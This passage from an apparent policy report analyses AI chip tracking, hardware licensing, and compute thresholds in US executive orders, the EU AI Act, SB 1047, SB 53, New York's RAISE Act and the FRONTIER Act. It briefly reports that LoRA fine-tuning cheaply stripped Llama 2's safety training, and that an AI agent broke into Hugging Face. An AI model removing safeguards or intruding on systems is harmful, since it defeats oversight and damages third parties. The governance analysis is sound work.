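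The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but the software covers only a little over 100,000 chips so far. The Center for a New American Security's median estimate is that smugglers took more than that into China in 2024 alone. A shell company that plans to relabel its chips and disappear won't install the software, so the visits after delivery may do more to stop smuggling. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

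Nvidia also has a commercial interest in not finding much diversion. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that as recently as October the company told *MIT Technology Review* that the known cases were "insignificant". Nvidia can also drop its own policy at any time. The Act would give that decision to the government and would apply to Nvidia's competitors too.

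### Licences, caps and limits built into the chip

The Act gives Commerce no way to switch off a chip that turns up in Shenzhen. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae, the bill would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before going online.

Researchers have studied a version called offline licensing, in which the chip checks the licence itself. A regulator or manufacturer signs a digital licence with a secret key, and the chip runs only if the signature is valid. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which the licence gives the chip an allowance that shrinks with each computation. Once the allowance runs out, the owner needs a new licence. Petrie would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than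 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

The same counter could enforce a cap on total operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes such caps as part of a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. But a cap on each chip does not by itself limit a training run. An H100 at 40% of peak speed performs about 10²¹ operations a month. If a regulator renewed an allowance of that size every month for 100,000 chips, their owner could still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. The regulator would also need to know how many chips each owner has and what those chips are doing, because serving a finished model to users would use up the allowance too.

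Limits on linking chips target the feared harm more directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the connections between chips, which could let a regulator verify which chips work together and restrict their number. A fixed set of 16 H100s could run many finished models but would be far too slow to train a frontier one. Developers could try to get around this limit, as with BIS's first limit on link speed, by arranging the work so that the sets exchange less data.

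### Which mechanisms are ready

Location checks are the most advanced of these ideas, and Nvidia's customers already use software that performs them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide co-written by Bruna Avellar, lists checks on a chip's final location among the measures governments could have in place in about a year.

The mechanisms that restrict what a chip can do are much further from deployment. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies' billing records are deployable now. On-chip counting of operations still needs research and development, and enforcement built into the hardware is among the least mature ideas. Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to adopt such mechanisms but concede that some, particularly those that need changes to hardware, are not ready.

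H100s contain counters that record operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and four more years to get them into wide use. If the companies started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be in wide use some time between 2032 and 2034, and most chips now in data centres would never have them.

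Tampering is the main research problem. An owner has the chip for years, and a government might spend heavily on defeating the lock. Ansari therefore thinks designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than unbreakable hardware. This is more realistic, but someone must then inspect the data centre in person, which a treaty could arrange more easily than an export rule.

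### Objections from owners and sellers

Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. China's government has voiced a similar fear. In July 2025 its cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and TRT World reports that the regulator has questioned whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems. Nvidia denies this. Security specialists say that engineers can build location checks without exposing customers' data, and signing a random number does reveal very little. But any software that answers outside servers gives attackers something new to target, so the risk depends on how well Nvidia writes it. A licensing system would be a far more tempting target, since anyone who stole the signing key or disrupted renewals might be able to stop a whole country's data centres.

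The CAIS Action Fund overstates the protection when it replies, in *The Chip Security Act*, that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Huizenga's text provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a location-based lock or physical changes to hardware for location checks. Commerce could not rely on the Act to demand them, but another clause preserves its powers under other laws.

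Under an expiring licence, a laboratory that had paid $300,000 for a server would need repeated permission to use it, and could lose its work because of an official's mistake or a change of government. Such a licence is closer to the doctor's certificate that Mill rejected than to the register he approved of. Nozick's principle would also require compensating a laboratory that lost the use of its chips without having endangered anyone. These objections are much weaker against a location check, which leaves the chip working whatever the result.

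The objection that tracking enables surveillance is harder to dismiss. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era of 'trusted trade'* argues that companies can confirm a chip's location without monitoring what the user does. That is true of the delay test, but the Act would also let Commerce record the current user of every exported chip, and Fleet Intelligence collects performance data as well as locations. A foreign company may reasonably object to giving an American supplier and an American agency a live inventory of its data centres.

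Tracking would probably cost a modest amount. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), expects BIS to need about ten more staff, at a total cost of $12 million by 2031. It also expects the Act's mandates to cost private companies less than $214 million a year, but that figure covers only the duty to answer Commerce's requests for information. It leaves out the audits and location checks because conditions attached to an export licence don't count as mandates under the rules for such estimates. According to Infobae, CSET concluded in September 2026 that network checks were the cheapest option. They would suit small owners better than audits, because an inspector's visit costs about the same for eight chips as for several hundred.

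Sellers worry most about losing foreign customers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether built-in controls would preserve or erode global trust in American technology. Chinese suspicion of Nvidia's chips predates any tracking law, and buyers elsewhere might also prefer a supplier that doesn't report to Washington. They have few good alternatives for now, but Huawei would gain if its chips improved.

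Supporters answer that tracking could increase sales, because a government that can confirm where chips are has less need to restrict whole countries. O'Gara and colleagues make this argument, though they think officials would need very high confidence before relaxing existing controls. It applies well to Malaysia, where exporters have needed licences since November 2026 because of the smuggling risk. A data centre there that could prove its chips had never moved would have a good case for easier treatment. But the Act only requires Commerce to report any recommendations for such flexibility to Congress, so foreign buyers would have to accept tracking with no guarantee of easier access.

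## Reporting duties tied to training compute: the 2023 US order and the EU AI Act

A location check can't show what a chip is computing, so governments that want to know about large training runs have had to ask the developers. Two laws tied a reporting duty to a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and it lasted less than 15 months. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is still in force, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers who break the Act's rules on large models.

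### Executive Order 14110

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model", defined as a broadly capable model that has at least tens of billions of weights and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the weights and how they were protected from theft, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make a model do harm. The tests covered biological weapons, software attacks and the model's ability to copy itself.

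Until the department set its own limits, the duty applied above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The biological limit was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model needs less compute and could help somebody design a dangerous virus. A university laboratory could afford eight H100 chips, which can perform 10²³ operations in a year.

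Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large cluster, including a private individual, also had to report where it was and how much computing power it had. The limit was 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second. In H100s, that comes to

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 chips.

This figure uses 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic the limit falls to about 51,000 chips, and the order didn't specify which to use. Colossus 1, which had 100,000 H100s in September 2024, was just under the 16-bit limit but nearly double the 8-bit one. BIS's TPP measure avoids this problem. On the 16-bit count, a cluster at the limit could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, so the limits on clusters and training runs are roughly consistent.

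The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from businesses to find out whether American industry can supply the national defence. In a draft rule published in September 2024, BIS said that makers of military equipment and security software would want to use these models, so the government needed to know who was building them and whether they were reliable and secure (Federal Register, 2024). The draft also mentions accidents and misuse by "non-state actors", but as problems for national defence. Harm to third parties, though prominent in the debate about AI, was secondary in the legal argument. The power to collect information also didn't allow the government to stop a training run, whatever companies reported.

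BIS sent out a first compulsory survey in January 2024, and the draft rule would have made reporting regular. Each quarter, developers would have had to tell BIS about any run above 10²⁶ operations that was under way or planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. After its last such run, a developer would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. The draft raised the link-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits a second. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so owners could not have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Universities could have counted as companies, and there would have been a separate survey for biological models.

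The expected reporting burden was small. BIS estimated that the rule would apply to between zero and 15 companies and take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. BIS also said the 10²⁶-operation threshold was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. That is no longer true, since training Grok 4 took about five times that amount.

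The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. An order he signed in June 2026 provides for limited government access to some advanced models before release and expressly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

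### Systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates most AI products according to what people use them for, but it has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under guidance from the European Commission, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The chapter's duties apply to the "provider", meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market, even from abroad.

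Every provider has to document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases the weights and other details under a free and open licence only has to do the last two.

Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, which includes this year's amendments). The Commission can also add a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

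Training compute includes more than the main run. The Act's preamble counts everything that is meant to improve the model before release, such as later fine-tuning and the making of artificial training data. An annex to the guidelines of the European Commission (2025) offers two ways to estimate the total. One uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The other uses the design of the model. For a standard language model,

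training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of words in the training data. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per weight to make a prediction, and about twice as much work again to calculate how to adjust the weights, which gives six operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the result is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the limit. The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*, a German trade article.

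A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or after it learns that the model will. Since a provider has to reserve thousands of chips in advance, it will usually know before training starts. The provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, it continues to classify the model as one with systemic risk.

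The provider must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce the risks from its development, sale and use. It must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attackers. These duties go well beyond reporting, but the provider doesn't need permission to train the model.

### What modifiers owe

Under the Commission's guidelines, people who adapt an existing model become providers only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For those who cannot find out or estimate that figure, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives a fallback threshold of a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

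| Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | H100s to reach it in a year | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10²² | EU duties for modifying an ordinary model of unknown size | 3 | $67,000 |
| 10²³ | EU duties for general-purpose models; former US reports on biological models | 8 | $200,000 |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | EU duties for modifying a systemic-risk model of unknown size | 270 | $6.7 million |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk | 800 | $20 million |
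| 10²⁶ | Former US reports on other models | 8,000 | $200 million |

Suppose a university laboratory trains a model on protein sequences with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which takes 16 H100s a year. It would probably have had to report this under the US order. The European rules on general-purpose models don't apply, because the model doesn't generate language or pictures. If the laboratory instead trains a language model of the same size, it still has no duties under those rules while it uses the model only for research, because the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Publishing the weights could make the university a provider, but only if the release counts as part of a commercial activity. As a provider releasing the model under an open licence, it would need a copyright policy and a summary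 of its training data.

A start-up with $2 million to spend can buy about 10²⁴ FLOP of extra training for Llama 3.1. That is under 3% of the original compute, so the start-up doesn't become a provider. It would have to spend about $25 million to cross the threshold, and would then owe all the duties for systemic risk, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If it instead spends $200,000 on 10²³ FLOP of extra training for a small model that took 2 × 10²³, it has used half of the original compute. It then has to document its changes and the data it added, even though it spent a tenth as much.

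A hobbyist who runs two RTX 4090 gaming cards for a week can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about 1/200 of the lowest figure in the table, so the hobbyist has no duties as a provider. The American order applied to individuals only if they owned the equivalent of about 300,000 such cards.

These results spare small users, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the one-third rule should. However, in 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported that they had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models with one graphics processor and less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*). No compute threshold that spares hobbyists could cover a change that takes so little compute, so a rule against it would have to apply to the developer that releases the weights. Under the Act, that developer must consider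 such risks if its model is in the systemic class.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Observador's *Bruxelas publica diretrizes sobre obrigações para fornecedores de modelos de IA* (2025) reported. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so Meta has until the 2027 deadline to bring it into compliance. The Commission's guidelines on these duties aren't binding, but they show how it will read the law.

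The EU amended the Act in July 2026, postponing many rules for high-risk products, such as AI used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. The rules for general-purpose models remain on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the 10²⁵ threshold is unchanged.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The higher figure is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up could in theory be fined more than its annual revenue. The article also requires fines to be proportionate, and a court can reduce them.

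The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set, on safety, security and outside testing, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies in October. A request doesn't mean that the Commission has found a violation.

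Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Meta has not signed it, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Providers can comply in other ways if they show that these are adequate. Following an official technical standard would give them a legal presumption of compliance, but as of October the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

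The Commission may not have enough staff to check what developers tell it. Its model evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). OpenAI and Anthropic each have thousands of employees and know far more about their own models than the Commission does.

The Act's coverage also has a gap. Soares describes an incident in July in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. The Act was written with this kind of harm to third parties in mind, but its duties depend on putting a model on the European market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the exception for purely internal use doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a company can't avoid the duties just by keeping such a model for its own operations in Europe. It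 is much less clear that the Act applies if a developer trains a model in Texas and uses it only there, even if the model then attacks a computer in Paris.

### The case for counting compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make a careful case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A regulator needs some way to pick out a few models for closer attention, and a developer can estimate training compute before training begins. Developers can test a model's capabilities only after at least some training, when the danger may already exist if the concern is that a model will escape control during development.

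Training compute is also related to what a model can do. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (OpenAI, 2020) found that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training compute rises, and some of the trends hold over a more than ten-million-fold range. Larger models have usually been able to do more, including more harmful things, although prediction error is not itself a measure of danger.

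A third advantage is that a compute threshold exempts most developers. A rule that applied to every model with a dangerous ability would force every small developer to test for it. BIS's limit would have covered at most 15 companies, all of which could easily afford the paperwork. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model. They don't think a developer's precautions should depend on compute.

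### The case against

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support such thresholds. Small models have repeatedly overtaken much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Better data and training methods, which a count of operations does not measure, explain much of this. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, also objected to the use of compute thresholds in the proposed American rule.

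DeepSeek-R1 is good evidence for Hooker's argument, because it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 with less than half the training compute of the EU's threshold. The AI Act therefore didn't presume that the model posed systemic risk, although the Commission could have classified it that way.

R1 also shows how much ability can come after the main training run. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that turning its V3 model into R1 had taken about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to train V3. V3's weights were public, so another company could have done the same work and created one of the best reasoning models in the world without becoming a provider under the one-third rule.

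Other methods cost even less. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of improving a finished model, such as letting it use tools or giving it better instructions. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute needed for the same effect on a test. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, typically for under 1% of the original training cost. A model can also do better by spending longer on each answer, and that compute counts as inference. The EU's cumulative count includes further training before release, but not what users do with the model afterwards.

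These objections are much stronger against a ban or a burdensome duty than against a reporting requirement. If a harmless model crosses the compute threshold, its developer spends a few hundred hours of staff time on reporting. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a worse error, and a more complicated filter won't prevent it unless officials have another way to learn about such models. The EU's power to classify smaller models helps here only if somebody tests them.

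### How fast a threshold loses its meaning

A threshold also becomes outdated because developers learn to get the same results with less compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that by 2019, matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a famous model from 2012, took 44 times less compute, so efficiency had improved about 1.7-fold a year.

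*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that the compute needed for a given score on standard tests of text prediction halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The uncertainty is large, with a range of five to 14 months. The estimate comes from an equation, fitted to more than 200 test results, that separates the effect of better methods from the effect of larger models and more data.

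In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models to measure how much each had contributed. These improvements, together with others they found in published papers, explained less than a 100-fold gain over 11 years, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing older designs with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that advantage grows with compute. Small developers may therefore have gained much less from better methods than the average suggests.

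Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. Whatever takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would then take

10²⁵ ÷ 3³ = 10²⁵ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

after three years. About 30 H100s could do that training in a year, for around $740,000 in rent. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Fall in compute needed | After three years (FLOP) | H100s for one year | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year (Gundlach, small models) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 240 | $6 million |
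| 1.8-fold (Ho, slow end) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 135 | $3.4 million |
| 2.8-fold (Ho, central estimate) | 4.4 × 10²³ | 35 | $900,000 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 30 | $740,000 |
| 5.3-fold (Ho, fast end) | 6.8 × 10²² | 5 | $140,000 |

Cheaper hardware would reduce the cost further. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year and rental prices fall to match, the $740,000 run would cost about $220,000 after three years. But all these estimates measure text prediction or image recognition, not the ability to attack a network or plan an experiment. They also describe the best methods known at the time, which large companies increasingly keep secret, so a laboratory with 30 chips might be a year or two behind.

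### Lower it, raise it or replace it

Whether the EU should lower its threshold depends on the harm it wants to prevent. If the concern is a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as methods improve, because the ability is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to produce. If the threshold fell threefold each year, it would reach 10²³ FLOP, the level of eight H100s running for a year, in a little over four years. By then thousands of universities and small firms might have to test their models and report to the Commission. That would be more results than 36 evaluators could read, and people who wanted to make a weapon still wouldn't file reports.

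If the concern is loss of control over models more capable than any before them, the threshold should rise. GPT-4 became the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. People have now used models of that size for years, and a regulator would learn little about new dangers from another one. A threshold of 10²⁶ would let the Commission's few evaluators concentrate on models whose abilities nobody has yet seen. The presumption would also no longer cover Llama 3.1, which seems a small loss.

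In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown offer a reason to accept a higher limit even when the abilities of concern stay the same. Better methods help large developers as well as small ones, so the companies with the most compute will usually discover a dangerous ability first. Their reports can give governments time to prepare before smaller developers can reach the same ability, which for biological weapons could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA. This works only if large developers look for the danger and report it honestly, and if governments act within the two or three years of warning they get.

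Tests of a model's abilities would measure its potential for harm more directly than compute does, but they come late in development, and a developer has a reason not to look hard for results it would dislike. Hooker would keep compute as one part of a risk index and adjust the threshold as the field changes. That is a reasonable approach for the EU, where the Commission can already amend the threshold and classify models on other grounds. The Commission could raise the general threshold to 10²⁶ operations and classify smaller models individually when tests show they are dangerous. A separate, lower threshold for models trained on biological data, as in the US order, would cover a danger that the EU's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out.

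Some American bills add a threshold based on money, because none of these changes would let a regulator distinguish a rich company from a poor one that used the same amount of compute.

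## Exempting small developers: from California's SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

The best known of these bills is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047. Its main duties would have applied to anyone, regardless of revenue, who trained a model using both more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Developers would have calculated that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so Google, for example, couldn't have lowered its total by counting only what its own chips cost to run.

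### SB 1047 and the cost of training

At October 2026 rents, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $200 million, so any training run above the bill's compute threshold would also exceed its $100 million cost threshold. If rents fell by more than half, each further fall would let developers use more computing without taking on any duties, because the bill adjusted the cost threshold for inflation but not for cheaper chips. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the cost threshold.

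The bill set a lower limit for anyone modifying a model that already exceeded the main limit. Modifiers would have taken on a developer's duties if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. The dollar figure adds little, since that much compute rents for about $60 million. Modifiers who used less compute would have had no developer duties, but whoever trained the original model would have had to test for the risks of later modifications. Much of the responsibility would therefore have stayed with a company that could afford it.

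Before training a model, a developer above the limit would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. It would then have had to test the model, and could not have released it if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at current rental prices, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million.

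SB 1047 would also have placed duties on operators of clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. When a customer rented enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. Unlike BIS's 2026 rule on rented compute, these duties would have applied to American customers in American data centres.

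The cluster limit left a gap. A data centre with 50,000 H100s is just below 10²⁰ operations a second, even in 8-bit arithmetic, but it can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. Its operator would have had no duty to ask who the customer behind such a run was, even though that customer would have had all the duties of a developer.

### The governor's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the expensive ones, and that a law limited to the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even for trivial uses, without considering whether they handled sensitive data or made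 critical decisions.

Answering these objections would require different laws. If small models are dangerous, the bill covered too few developers, and the legislature should have added a test for such models, as Biden's order did with its lower threshold for biological models. But the bill covered too many developers if the danger depends on how a model is used. Newsom did not say which change would have persuaded him to sign the bill.

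Later events partly supported Newsom's point about small models. DeepSeek-R1, released less than four months after the veto, did as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests, although its training needed only about 4% of the compute in SB 1047's main threshold. Those test results do not show that R1 was dangerous.

The objection about use is weaker. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that if developers can build such systems unsafely, nobody can enforce restrictions on what users then do with them. This is convincing for the harms the bill was meant to prevent, because a model that escapes its developer's control does not stay in the low-risk use someone bought it for.

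The bill's supporters had not tried to cover small models. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that the $100 million and $10 million thresholds would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Wiener considered this a reason to support the bill, although for Newsom it was close to a reason for rejecting it.

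### California and New York turn to revenue

Newsom then asked a group led by three academics and policy experts to study the question. The group's June 2025 report influenced Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the final version much narrower than SB 1047 in its analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025).

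SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops its training-cost test. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised this figure from $100 million in an earlier draft to meet opponents' concerns. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's duty on cluster operators and its separate limit for modified models.

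All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, so a smaller company above the compute limit that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't face that fine.

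New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations for over $100 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It exempted accredited universities doing academic research. It also counted some cheaper models as frontier models if a developer had made them by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, and had spent more than $5 million on compute for them. A small company that distilled somebody else's model would still have been exempt, because it would not have spent $100 million in total.

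Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's figures of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days.

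Later bills also used the $500 million figure. A Utah bill that failed in early 2026 used it together with 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). So did the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026 by two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would place binding duties on companies above that figure that had trained the most powerful models.

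### The FRONTIER Act's three levels

Obernolte and Trahan moved the draft's safety rules into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaces the single revenue figure with three levels of duty. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the higher two also depend on the finances of the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

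- A frontier developer has trained such a model or started to. It must publish a report when it releases a model and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must register, publish a risk plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan.
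- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It must also hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough, with a report at least every six months.

Development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and testing. The bill does not list the cost of serving users, which is a large part of what a successful company spends on computing. A developer must meet both financial conditions to move up a level, so one that spends heavily on development but sells little stays at the lowest level.

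At every level, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier developer's training, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

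Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The bill directs officials to consider more efficient training methods, which is odd, because such methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model and are therefore a reason to lower the threshold. SB 1047 would have let the state raise or lower its compute threshold. Under SB 53, California's technology department can recommend changes each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

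The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also have barred states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers in this area. Suppose a company has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development in three years. California counts it as a large developer, but the FRONTIER Act would not. The introduced version would therefore have freed the company from California's duty to publish a risk plan.

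Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under it, the company would presumably keep its Californian duties. No new bill text had been published by the end of November, and the original bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

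### Three developers and a fourth

The table applies these tests to three developers. A hobbyist runs two gaming cards for a week. A start-up with little revenue spends $20 million on rented chips, which buys about 10²⁵ FLOP. A leading laboratory trains a model with as much compute as Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and is above every financial limit.

| Law or bill | Test | Hobbyist | Start-up | Leading laboratory |
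|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, new model (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | No duties | No duties | All duties |
| SB 1047, modified model (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million | No duties | No duties: enough money, a third of the compute | All duties, if the modification is that large |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue in a year | No duties | No duties | All duties |
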